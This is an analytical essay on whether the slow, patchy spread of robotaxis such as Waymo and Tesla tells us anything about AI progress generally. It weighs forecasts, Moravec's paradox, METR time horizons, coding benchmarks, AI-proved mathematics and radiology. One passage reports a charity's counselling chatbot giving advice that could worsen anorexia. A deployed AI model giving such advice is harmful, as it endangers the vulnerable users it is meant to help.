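Robotaxi companies have avoided the countryside, but this tells us little about whether their software could drive there, because economics could also explain it. A $125,000 van loses about $68 in value each day. In a village where people order five rides a day, that comes to nearly $14 a ride, before counting the cost of driving the long empty miles between customers. Dolgov also expects economics to decide when Waymo reaches thinly populated areas. Because companies have stayed away, there is no public record of driverless cars on unlit lanes, gravel or single-track roads, so whether they would cope there is untested.

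In his October 2025 interview, Karpathy said Waymo couldn't go to every part of a city and suspected that it avoided places with a poor mobile signal. He immediately added that he knew nothing about Waymo's system and was "just making stuff up".

Waymo's cars can steer and brake without a cellular signal, but they need one to ask a remote assistant for help, so a car that gets stuck in a dead zone might have to wait for someone to come and find it. That would be a sensible reason for Waymo to leave dead zones out of its service area, but there is no public evidence that it does so.

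### One network for everywhere

Tesla, the British company Wayve and the Canadian company Waabi are betting that they can avoid most of the city-by-city work. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes their "end-to-end" systems, in which a neural network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. The companies train the network on driving from many places. If it learns to drive in general, as people do, it should be able to handle a street it has never encountered.

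Waymo has tried this. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar". Dolgov says such a system handles normal driving surprisingly well but is orders of magnitude less reliable than a driverless car needs to be. Waymo therefore adds a separate layer of software that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since a higher safety bar favours the company with the longest record. Axios rightly says that Waymo's experience doesn't settle the debate.

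The two approaches are more similar than they sound. Waymo also relies on large networks trained on data from many cities, and has been replacing its specialised models with fewer, bigger ones. Apart from sensors and maps, the companies differ mainly in what they do first. Waymo removes the driver early, in a small area, and then enlarges the area. Tesla lets its software drive almost anywhere while the owner watches, and tries to remove the need to watch.

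Tesla's supervised system is good evidence that one network can attempt most American roads without local preparation, but poor evidence of how often the network would fail unsupervised. If an owner drives 12,000 miles in a year without ever needing to prevent a crash, the formula used for Waymo's clean miles shows only that the need arises less than about once every 4,000 miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities go about 265,000 miles between injury crashes. Tesla can pool all its owners' miles, but when an owner brakes early, it can only estimate what the car would have done. Waymo calls improved driver assistance a "false summit" partly because people compensate for problems without noticing.

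### What Tesla's expansion shows

Tesla's robotaxis are a better test, because many of them have nobody to correct them. Kothari reports in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that by November 2026, ten months after Tesla first removed the monitors from cars in Austin, the service was driverless in Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Waymo took more than five years from its first public driverless service to reach that many cities. Tesla's expansion was fast, even considering that it started later, when much better AI was available to everyone.

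Tesla's advertised service areas overstate how widely its robotaxis are available. Its San Antonio area covered about 274 square miles on the first day, compared with 59 for Waymo, according to a crowd-sourced tracker cited by Schock (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi startet in San Antonio*. But Schock cautions that in other Texas cities passengers could often book rides in only part of the advertised area. In Houston, Tesla had 34 cars to cover its enlarged zone (Lambert (2026), in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*). The tracker's creator found that the zone included downtown locations Tesla wouldn't serve, and the app quoted 40 minutes for a two-block trip (Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly 'fake'*).

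Bouchard wrote in 2025 that Tesla's attempt to reach general autonomy through scale "turns out not to have worked". This was premature as a judgment on whether Tesla's approach could produce a driverless taxi at all. Within a few months, Tesla began removing its safety monitors, using the kind of system Bouchard had dismissed.

The verdict still holds for driving *anywhere*, but only as a description of the present. Tesla's driverless cars operate within set boundaries in two warm states with permissive rules. Its Bay Area cars still carry drivers, which Kothari attributes to California's regulations. Tesla has not made public how much local testing and tuning it does before opening a city. If it does a lot, its expansion resembles Waymo's and gives little support to the idea that one network can work everywhere.

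Winter driving in Michigan should provide more evidence. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) reports that Tesla and Waymo are both bringing their cars to metro Detroit, Tesla's with only cameras and Waymo's with lidar and radar as well. If Tesla's cars drive there without monitors through January, Bouchard's view will be hard to defend. If they don't drive whenever it snows, the cause could be the cameras, the network or Tesla's caution, and outsiders may struggle to tell which.

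### Cars that people can buy

Tesla owners still have to watch the road. In October 2026 the company said unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars in the middle of 2027. *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) reports that the company also said it was trying to deliver the first Cybercabs to private buyers by the end of 2026. Dow objects that if the car arrives before the software, the owner will have no way to drive it.

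Even with self-driving software, a car without a steering wheel can only be used within its operating domain. A Level 4 car that drove itself on dry city streets could be very useful to a family if somebody could take the wheel for the rest of the trip, but a Cybercab with the same abilities would have to turn back at the boundary.

Private cars are also harder to support than taxis. Waymo can clean its sensors at a depot every day and call a whole fleet back before a storm, while a private car may be 200 miles from home with mud on its cameras. Dolgov thinks Waymo's system may eventually go into privately owned cars, especially where there are too few people for a taxi service, but Waymo has the least experience in those places.

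### Is Level 5 a fair test?

When The Michigan Engineer's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses "prescience and patience"* (2025) asked how long Level 5 would take, Dolgov answered, "I tend to avoid making specific predictions about Level 5 timelines." He said the real challenge was building confidence that the technology could manage any situation, rather than the technology's capabilities. That distinction is hard to accept given the freeway closures, where Waymo lacked grounds for confidence because its cars kept doing the wrong thing.

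Level 5 is arguably too strict a standard. Many people won't drive at night, in snow or on freeways, yet we still say they can drive. Someone who passed a driving test in Phoenix may legally drive in Minnesota in January with no experience of snow. A Level 5 car has to handle any place and conditions that a typical driver could manage, which is more than most people ever attempt.

But a human driver from Phoenix can go to Minnesota, slow down and usually arrive, without engineers preparing the state first. Level 5 is too strict if it means a car must never refuse a trip, but it's a reasonable test of whether a car can cope with places and conditions its makers didn't prepare for. No robotaxi company has shown yet that its cars can do this.

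Karpathy's standard, that people no longer need a driving licence, is more about people's lives than the car's abilities. It's easier to meet than Level 5 in some ways, since someone who never leaves central Phoenix could give up driving today, and a city could get by without robotaxis on its three snowiest days if the trains ran. But it's also harder in one way, because almost everyone would still need a licence if a Level 5 car cost $500,000.

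It also requires very high coverage. Suppose robotaxis could handle 99% of the trips of someone who makes 1,000 car trips a year. That person would still have ten trips left, perhaps to a cabin in the mountains or a relative's farm, and would probably keep a driving licence for those trips.

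## Whether trouble with driving is evidence about AI in general

Robotaxis can't yet drive everywhere people do, and many writers treat this as evidence about AI as a whole. After Waymo recalled about 4,000 cars that could drive into freeway construction zones, Sullivan (2026), in *As AI enteres the real world, it’s going to crash*, called the fault "a ridiculous engineering failure", since construction is common on highways. Sullivan also predicted that AI in general would plateau as it entered the real world.

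One company's recall of its self-driving cars isn't enough to show that AI in general is in trouble. Anyone who generalizes from cars to all of AI has to explain why trouble with one would suggest trouble with the other, and people have given quite different explanations.

### A minimum wait for AGI

Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, argued in 2019 roughly as follows:

1. An AI with the general abilities of a person could drive a car at least as well as a person.
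2. Cars that can drive themselves anywhere are 30 to 50 years away.
3. AGI is therefore at least 30 to 50 years away, and probably further, because driving is a small part of what people can do.

Brooks claimed that anything with AGI could drive, so AGI can't arrive before self-driving does. That conclusion follows from the premises. Some readers thought he was claiming that a car needs AGI to drive, but he wasn't.

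One reader asked whether an AGI would have to be able to drive, since driving seems closer to reflex than to reasoning. Brooks answered that an AI that can't do what people can learn to do isn't as general as a person, and so isn't AGI. This makes the first premise true by definition, but it also means the argument can't prove anything about when AI will surpass people at other tasks. AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, when nobody had a Level 5 car. An AI that did most office and laboratory work but couldn't drive would fall short of AGI in Brooks's sense and still transform the economy.

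The second premise is weaker. Brooks took the figure from Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project and by then ran Aurora. Urmson had said that driverless cars would join the roads slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years". Another reader posted interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and a gradual spread over the following decades. Brooks replied that Urmson clearly meant Level 5, but none of the quotations mentions it. Urmson seems to have been estimating how long driverless cars would take to spread, and the first car that can drive anywhere could arrive well before they have finished spreading.

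The argument is also partly circular. If someone built an AGI in 2035, it could presumably learn to drive soon afterwards, or design software that could. So anyone who is sure that driving will take until 2049 has already assumed that nobody will build AGI before then.

### If AGI were close, would driving be solved?

Yarrow Bouchard argued in 2025 that if AGI were a few years away, somebody should already have solved driving, which is much narrower than general intelligence. Nobody had, so Bouchard concluded that AGI wasn't close. Bouchard also argued that both fields are held back because neural networks need enormous amounts of data and still do badly in situations that are rare in that data.

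Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, had already made a similar argument from several cases. They called self-driving "child's play" compared with AGI, noting that people have trained rats and goldfish to drive small vehicles. Their other cases were walking robots, radiology and a project to simulate a worm with only 302 nerve cells. The project's leaders had expected to succeed by 2020 at the latest, but the simulated worm still couldn't crawl or eat. If such tasks take this long, they argued, AI that does nearly all valuable work as cheaply as people must be far off. They put the chance of such AI by 2043 at 0.4%.

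The more surprising trouble with driving would be if AGI were near, the more that trouble should lower anyone's estimate that it is. Suppose someone starts with a 30% chance that AGI is near, and thinks that if it isn't, there's a 95% chance that driving would still be unsolved.

| Chance that driving would still be unsolved if AGI were near | Revised chance that AGI is near |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8% |
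| 50% | 18% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 95% | 30% |

In the top row, the two possibilities have weights of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665, so the first has about 8% of the total. Bouchard's argument depends on an assumption like the one in that row, that driving almost always comes well before AGI, because the delay in driving is hardly evidence if driving could easily come last.

Some of the facts behind the 2023 version have also changed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that Waymo hadn't reached human-level performance after 14 years, and they treated its $30 billion valuation as a sign that investors had doubts. Waymo now reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and investors valued it at $126 billion in February 2026. By the same reasoning, the higher valuation counts in AI's favour.

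Sanders later said he would think AGI much more likely if robotaxis could quickly learn to drive in new areas with unfamiliar signs and rules, so that they spread rapidly across all countries. He wouldn't change his view if by 2030 they were common across the US but rare elsewhere, and private driverless cars were still rare. So far, events look more like the second outcome.

### Moravec's paradox

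Paul Christiano, who lost his bets on self-driving cars, says we don't know whether driving is easier for a machine than science or engineering. People who expect machines to master driving early are usually thinking of how easy it is for humans. But humans evolved to perceive the world and react to it quickly, so driving may feel easy only because we're so good at it.

This is a version of Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his explanation that our senses and movements draw on a billion years of evolution, while deliberate reasoning is a thin, recent layer on top. Moravec thought reasoning seemed hard only because people hadn't had long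 to get good at it.

Wei (2014), in *Moravec's Paradox and self-driving cars*, applied the paradox to Google's cars years before the industry missed its deadlines, so people didn't make it up afterward to excuse the delay. Wei quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had predicted that machines would threaten stock analysts and engineers while gardeners and cooks kept their jobs for decades.

But the evidence for the paradox is poor. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has ever tested it on a fair sample of tasks. He sorts tasks into four groups:

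| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Playing tic-tac-toe, judging how bright a picture is | Playing soccer |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting share prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

AI researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and AI, or hard for both, because there's little to gain from working on them. Suppose 100 tasks were split evenly among four groups: easy for both, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for AI. We couldn't then use how hard people find a task to predict how hard it is for AI. But if researchers discussed only the 50 tasks in the last two groups, such as soccer and web search, every example they gave would fit Moravec's paradox.

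Narayanan adds that computer vision was a standard example of a task that was hard for machines until it improved dramatically around 2012. Pinker's examples of hard engineering problems included recognising a face and answering a question, and software now does both.

The paradox therefore can't support a confident prediction that AI will master office work before driving. But Christiano claims only that driving could be as hard for a machine as science, and a few clear cases where a task's difficulty for humans misled people about its difficulty for machines are enough to make that plausible. Those cases should move a reader out of the top row of the probability table, but not all the way to the bottom.

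Mitchell's paper opens with failed forecasts that self-driving cars would arrive by 2020, as a warning against optimism about AI. Yet two of the mistakes it describes are also reasons not to use driving to measure the distance to AGI. One is assuming that what people find easy is easy for machines. The other is assuming that every advance in AI lies on a single line to general intelligence, which the engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. If tasks don't lie on one line, neither success nor failure at a narrow task shows how far away AGI is.

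### Is driving an unusual job?

Christiano also thinks driving depends more on vigilance than most work does. Nearly every minute is easy, and a driver mainly has to avoid mistakes in the rare minutes that aren't. A software engineer can stop to think, write tests and check the result. In many jobs, an exceptional moment is more a chance to do something valuable than a risk of disaster. He therefore considers it a mistake to conclude from driving that unreliability will hold AI back everywhere.

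Still, he concedes an important part of the sceptics' case. He thinks the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than outsiders would guess from test scores, and that it will recur throughout machine learning. He says he underestimated it for driving, and made similar mistakes about other AI systems before he worked in the field.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the example of a charity that built a chatbot to counsel people with eating disorders, then shut it down within days because it gave advice that could make anorexia worse. The charity said it had seen nothing like this in thousands of test conversations. The harmful advice may have been too rare for the tests to catch, or real patients may have asked things that the testers didn't. Either way, the chatbot had the same kind of trouble as self-driving cars, even though it didn't operate in the physical world.

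Others reply that self-driving cars were delayed because they ran on an older kind of AI. Engineers built separate parts for recognising objects and planning a path, then joined them with hand-written rules, whereas a modern language model is one large network. Tesla's driverless taxis, which rely mostly on one large network, give this reply some support. But Waymo still keeps a separate layer of checks, and a company that wants a language model to do equally dangerous work may well need one too.

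Some people also blame the sensors, because Tesla's cameras had a resolution of only 1.2 megapixels for years. Sceptics answer that people drive with two eyes, and that a general intelligence shouldn't need lasers to do the same.

Limited computing power is a better excuse for the cars' failure. Christiano made this case in a reply to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who had estimated that a human brain performs at least 10^20 operations a second. If driving uses even 1% of the brain, it needs 10^18. Christiano thought the computers in self-driving cars managed about 10^14, a ten-thousandth of that. By the pair's own estimates, then, the cars should have failed however good their software was, so the failure can't show that the software lacked something.

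He also accused them of counting the same evidence more than once. They believed that AI lacked both the right algorithms and enough computing power, and either shortage would explain the trouble with cars. So they couldn't also treat that trouble as independent evidence of a third obstacle, that AI learns too slowly from real experience. This matters because they multiplied the chances of overcoming each obstacle, which they put at 60% for finding the right algorithms, 40% for fast enough learning and 16% for cheap enough computing. That leaves under 4% before they consider wars, robots or regulation.

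Sanders called the point about computing an excellent argument but wasn't fully persuaded. He answered that cars with so little computing power still did badly in crowded car parks, on unmapped routes, and when a firefighter waved them past a burning vehicle. Perhaps those situations need far more computing than ordinary driving does.

Robotaxis have improved a lot since that exchange, and their computers are still small. Pony.ai's newest taxi performs about 10^15 operations a second and carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. Outsiders can't yet tell whether fixing the remaining failures would take much more computing than that. If it wouldn't, the failures can't be blamed on small computers, but if it would, they are weak evidence about a far larger model in a data centre.

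### The mood of 2018

In January 2025 Lee wrote that the mood in the AI industry felt a lot like that of the self-driving industry in 2018. By the end of 2018, the mood in the self-driving industry had soured. *The hype around driverless cars came crashing down in 2018* (Lee, 2018) describes the "hype cycle", a model from the consulting firm Gartner in which people are first too optimistic about a technology, then too pessimistic, and later realistic.

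An industry's optimism partly reflects its need for money. Jack Stilgoe, who studies the governance of new technology at University College London, told Bodnar (2019), in *A scientist's opinion*, that start-ups have "little choice but to pretend this will happen quickly". If every young industry that needs billions of dollars talks this way, the talk doesn't help us predict which ones will succeed. Lee's comparison is therefore a good reason to distrust the dates AI executives give, though only weak evidence that AI will fail.

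Christiano noticed that people who worked on self-driving cars thought his forecast for cars was much too optimistic, whereas the AI researchers he most respected thought his forecast for AI was too low. He made that AI forecast in 2023, giving a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. He said the delay with cars had tempered his expectations for AI, but not enough to bring him below 30%. But insiders can all be wrong, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

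It's also hard to tell where a technology is in the hype cycle. According to Intelligent Transport's *Warning*, Gartner placed autonomous vehicles just past the peak of expectations in 2016. In 2018 it split them into Levels 4 and 5, putting Level 4 past the peak and Level 5 before it. "AI" covers far more than self-driving does, so it could have parts at every stage at once.

Disappointment with cars doesn't always spread to the rest of AI either. Mitchell quotes the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who warned in 1984 that funding for the whole field could collapse if autonomous vehicles "fail to roll". Funding did fall about five years later, in what people called an AI winter. But after carmakers missed their 2020 deadlines, investment in AI grew enormously.

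### Driving as a model of how AI spreads

In a January 2024 essay, Karpathy used self-driving differently, as a model of how automation spreads through society. This use requires cars that work in at least some places, so Waymo's success since then makes the comparison more useful. Narayanan draws a similar lesson. He writes that Waymo's cars were on public roads more than 15 years ago, so governments had plenty of time to plan for drivers who might lose their jobs. They mostly didn't, and some people now want to ban the cars.

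In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, Stilgoe (2018) also treated the cars as more than a test of machine learning, calling them a test case for how society learns to govern a new technology. Self-driving cars could spread slowly even if AI were very capable, so people who expect AGI soon can accept this use of the comparison.

Cars may spread more slowly than most AI. Waymo has to buy another vehicle for every couple of dozen daily rides and prepare each city in turn, while a software company can release a new model to all its customers in a day. Those customers may still take years to reorganise their work around it, as factories did with electric motors.

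### One case, chosen afterwards

People who cite driving as a warning chose it after they knew self-driving cars were late. They could have chosen the board game Go. One of Brooks's readers pointed out that experts in 2014 thought a program that could beat the best players was at least ten years away, and AlphaGo did it in 2016. Suppose half of all hard AI tasks take much longer than expected. Someone who looks only for a late one will always find one, and will learn nothing about the other half.

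Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used four cases, but their sample is still biased because they chose tasks on which progress had disappointed people. A fairer method would be to list the tasks that experts in, say, 2015 thought were nearly solved and count how many took longer than expected.

The lesson of driving also depends on when someone draws it:

| Date | The state of self-driving | The apparent lesson for AI |
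|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Executives promise driverless cars within a few years | Hard problems are about to fall |
| 2019 | No driverless service is open to the general public | Useful AI may be decades away |
| Late 2025 | Waymo has about 3,000 cars, and Tesla's taxis carry monitors | AI can work and still not pay |
| December 2026 | Waymo gives over half a million rides a week but has no driverless freeway rides | AI arrives late, with gaps |

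The last row changes what Lee's comparison implies. If AI in January 2025 was where self-driving was in 2018, we might expect a limited public service after two years, in 2027, and a large but patchy one after eight, in 2033. That would disappoint some AI companies, but it's far sooner than Brooks suggested.

### What decides whether the comparison transfers

Most people who compare driving with other AI tasks point to excitement and missed deadlines in both, without showing that whatever delayed cars also affects the other task. Six features matter most:

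| Feature | In driving | A task that shares it | A task that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | One mistake can kill | Setting drug doses unattended | Suggesting names for a pet |
| Ease of checking | A car can't take back a bad turn, and rare faults take millions of miles to find | Counselling patients | Playing chess |
| Time pressure | The car may have less than a second | Interpreting live speech | Translating a novel |
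| Computing limits | The computer has to fit in the car | Steering a small drone | Answering questions from a data centre |
| Physical deployment | Every extra taxi costs tens of thousands of dollars | Cooking in restaurants | Sorting email |
| Permission to operate | Governments can keep the cars off the road | Prescribing medicine | Proofreading a letter |

The ease of checking probably matters most, because it also affects how fast an AI can learn. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, completed 44 million games in nine hours, and a computer could score each one instantly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders contrast this with self-driving, where companies need years and billions of dollars to collect experience on real roads. A robot chef would have a similar problem, since it can't practice by baking a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a person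 can. Narayanan thinks legal reasoning is hard for the same reason, since nobody can quickly and accurately grade millions of legal arguments for an AI.

A dangerous task can also be much less like driving if people can check the AI's work before using it. If an AI designs a bridge badly, people could die, but engineers can examine the design for months before anyone builds it. The AI saves them work only if checking a design is easier than producing one.

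Many jobs share only some of these features. An AI that interprets in a criminal court has to keep up with live speech, and a mistranslated answer could send someone to prison. The history of self-driving cars suggests that an impressive demonstration would come years before the system was reliable enough to work alone. But the system could run on a large computer far from the courtroom, and once it worked and judges allowed it, a thousand courts could start using it without waiting for anyone to build a fleet.

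## The comparison tested on software, mathematics and radiology

If driving's relevance to another task depends on how much harm errors do and how easy the work is to check, AI should have progressed faster where people can easily catch its mistakes. Software, mathematics and radiology differ a lot in this respect, and each has a record of predictions and results to compare with driving.

### Driving on the same scale as other tasks

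METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* put Tesla's supervised driving software on this scale alongside programming, science questions and mathematics contests.

Driving doesn't come in tasks of fixed length, so METR had to convert distances into times:

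1. It took the average distance between disengagements from a website that collects Tesla owners' reports.
2. It gave city and highway miles equal weight.
3. It turned miles into time by assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways.
4. It multiplied the result by ln 2, or about 0.69.

The last step converts the average time between disengagements into a time horizon, the length of drive a car has a 50% chance of completing without one. If disengagements occur at a constant rate and average k minutes apart, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k), which equals one half when t = k × ln 2. For example, METR's speeds average 40 mph over equal city and highway miles, so a car that averages 200 miles between disengagements averages five hours between them. Its time horizon is about three and a half hours.

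On this measure, Tesla's time horizon doubled about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months for time horizons in software and reasoning. If both trends lasted five years, Tesla's horizon would grow eightfold, while a horizon that doubled every four months would grow about 33,000-fold.

METR's figure also implies slower progress than Karpathy's march of nines. Doubling the horizon halves the failures per mile, so cutting them tenfold would take about five and a half years, while Karpathy estimated about two years at Tesla. Either his rule of thumb is too optimistic or the owners' reports are a poor guide to the rate of progress.

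There are good reasons to doubt the reports, which come from volunteers. METR notes that owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to work. They may also take over because the car is annoying the driver behind, which is at most a minor failure. Most importantly, METR had no usable figures for Waymo, which it thought was probably far ahead. The 20-month figure therefore applies only to one company's supervised product, and we don't know how fast the best driverless cars were improving.

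The software figures come from benchmarks, which are cheap to run and score but which METR expects to be easier than real work. The driving data came from real roads, so part of the gap between the software and driving results may come from comparing tests with ordinary use.

The 50% standard also suits software better than driving. At a constant failure rate, a car with a one-hour time horizon would be 99% reliable only on trips of about 52 seconds or less. Nobody would use it as a taxi, but a programmer can get a lot from an AI that fails at half of its hour-long tasks, provided the failures are easy to spot.

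METR also found that AI's time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by clicking and typing than on software and reasoning tasks, but were growing about as fast. AI may therefore catch up within a few years on a task where it is far behind. Driving was an exception because AI improved at it slowly.

Time horizons on software tasks have since grown beyond what METR's tests can reliably measure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

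### Software: who writes the code, and who accepts it

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve, according to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. In October 2025, about a month after the later deadline, he said at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference that the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. No reliable count covers the whole industry, so we don't know whether or when it reached 90%. By June 2026, however, *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) described AI-generated code as becoming the dominant path to production.

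Amodei's forecast proved much more accurate than Musk's promise of a million robotaxis, though it was also easier to fulfil. Anthropic's engineers could start using a new model the day it was ready, without permits or new vehicles, and they had strong reasons to do so.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much work is left for people. In 1995 a computer steered 98.2% of the way across America, but two researchers still had to sit in the van. Amodei said programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, how it should work with other code, and whether its design was secure, though he expected AI to take over those tasks eventually.

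A better test is whether the people responsible for a program would accept what the AI wrote. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, asked more than 20 open-source maintainers, the people who decide which proposed changes to "merge" into a project, to create such a test. Each maintainer spent over 40 hours per task writing down what an acceptable change would have to do.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the newest version, is harder than the first. It adds more requirements that a good engineer would infer without being told. For instance, if a request mentions a bug in one part of a program and a similar part has the same bug, the AI should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 led the October results with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. The next month Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude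 Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The 49.1% is an average score, not the share of Fable's changes that maintainers would merge. A change that breaks any essential rule scores zero, while one that passes them all gets a mark for overall quality. Because no change can score more than 100%, at least 49.1% of them must have passed every essential rule, and the true share could be much higher.

There's no human score to compare it with either. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because reviewers kept finding subtle problems in the merged versions. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole in code that people had already accepted. Human programmers might therefore fall well short of 100% too.

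Still, Cognition concludes that software engineering by AI agents "remains far from solved", because models misread what users want and people have to step in. Cognition has little reason to exaggerate the faults of coding agents, since it sells one, but it was also launching a new benchmark and had a reason to show that the benchmark is hard. METR similarly found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

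Human review also affects cost, because a reviewer, like a safety monitor in a self-driving taxi, can cost more than the machine. Fable 5.2 costs $8 for every million tokens (fragments of words) it reads and $40 for every million it writes. If it read five million and wrote 200,000 while doing a day's programming, the bill would be $48. An engineer paid $100 an hour would cost $800 for the same day. If the engineer instead spent two hours checking the AI's work, the total would be $248, about four-fifths of it for the checking.

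Unlike a safety monitor in a self-driving car, a code reviewer can work after the AI has finished and reject a bad change before anyone runs it. This is why software companies could use AI widely even while it made frequent mistakes. The comparison with self-driving cars is more relevant to the mistakes that reviewers miss, which can remain in a program for years before someone exploits them.

### Mathematics: one success is enough

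In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Someone reasoning by analogy with self-driving cars could have dismissed this as a demonstration, because the problems were short, other people had chosen them, and the answers were already known. Research mathematics might have seemed as far off as public robotaxis were after Karpathy's ride in Palo Alto.

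It took about sixteen months. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

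Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples to general claims made up only about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions to 63% of them and solutions to special cases of another 27%. One paper ruled out zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, in certain regions where nobody had been able to do so. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought such a result was "complete science fiction".

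OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made at least some progress on 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. Such a low success rate matters little when failures are easy to discard. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that a typical result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000, which is cheap for a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

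This works only if someone can tell good proofs from bad ones. People can't always do so, since a long proof can contain an error that every reader misses. Gwern's essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* notes that when a published proof is found to be flawed, the claim is usually true anyway. But experience with self-driving cars gives us reason to distrust assurances that something is usually right.

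Lean, a programming language for proofs, removes most of this worry. The author writes out every logical step, and a small program checks that each one follows from the steps before it. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. Because every step is checked, nobody needs to estimate an error rate from a sample, as regulators must with cars. As djbinder puts it, "once a theorem is proven it stays proven", so a proof needs to pass only once.

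People still have to check that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians think it means, because a correct proof of the wrong statement is useless. This can take much less work than reading the proof. OpenAI's paper on the zeta function is 199 pages long, but its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came with 17 million lines of Lean (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*), too many for anyone to check by eye.

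Only 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof. Human readers still have to check the others, which may contain hidden errors. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. More results may come with Lean proofs as AI gets better at writing them. Anthropic reports that its new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

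Even with that gap, mathematics is the clearest case against inferring slow progress elsewhere from driving.

### What mathematicians do besides solving problems

Mathematicians' work includes compiling problems as well as solving them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, who sometimes stated them ambiguously. Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each one, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). If an AI proves a badly stated version, the result may not be interesting.

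Mathematicians also invent definitions, choose which questions are worth asking, teach, and explain why a result is true. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes William Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is understanding, not theorems by themselves. On this view, a university that received 372 correct proofs that nobody understood would have gained much less than it seemed.

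The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. But in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he expects that people who understood the new ideas would find uses for them, and he sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central. He acknowledges that people could leave the understanding to AI as well.

So these other parts of the job aren't necessarily safe from automation. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes a participant at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians who said AI would very shortly be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". The record of solved problems supports part of that forecast. It's much harder to score an AI on whether it asks good questions, because no tool can check them the way Lean checks proofs.

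### Radiology: a task inside a job

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, a period that ended in late 2026.

In 2017 a Stanford team reported that its software, CheXNet, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. But all the X-rays came from one institution. The next year, Zech and colleagues trained similar software and tested it at hospitals it hadn't learned from, where it did significantly worse in three of five comparisons. Moving the software to a new hospital, with different machines and patients, was a bit like moving a robotaxi to a new city.

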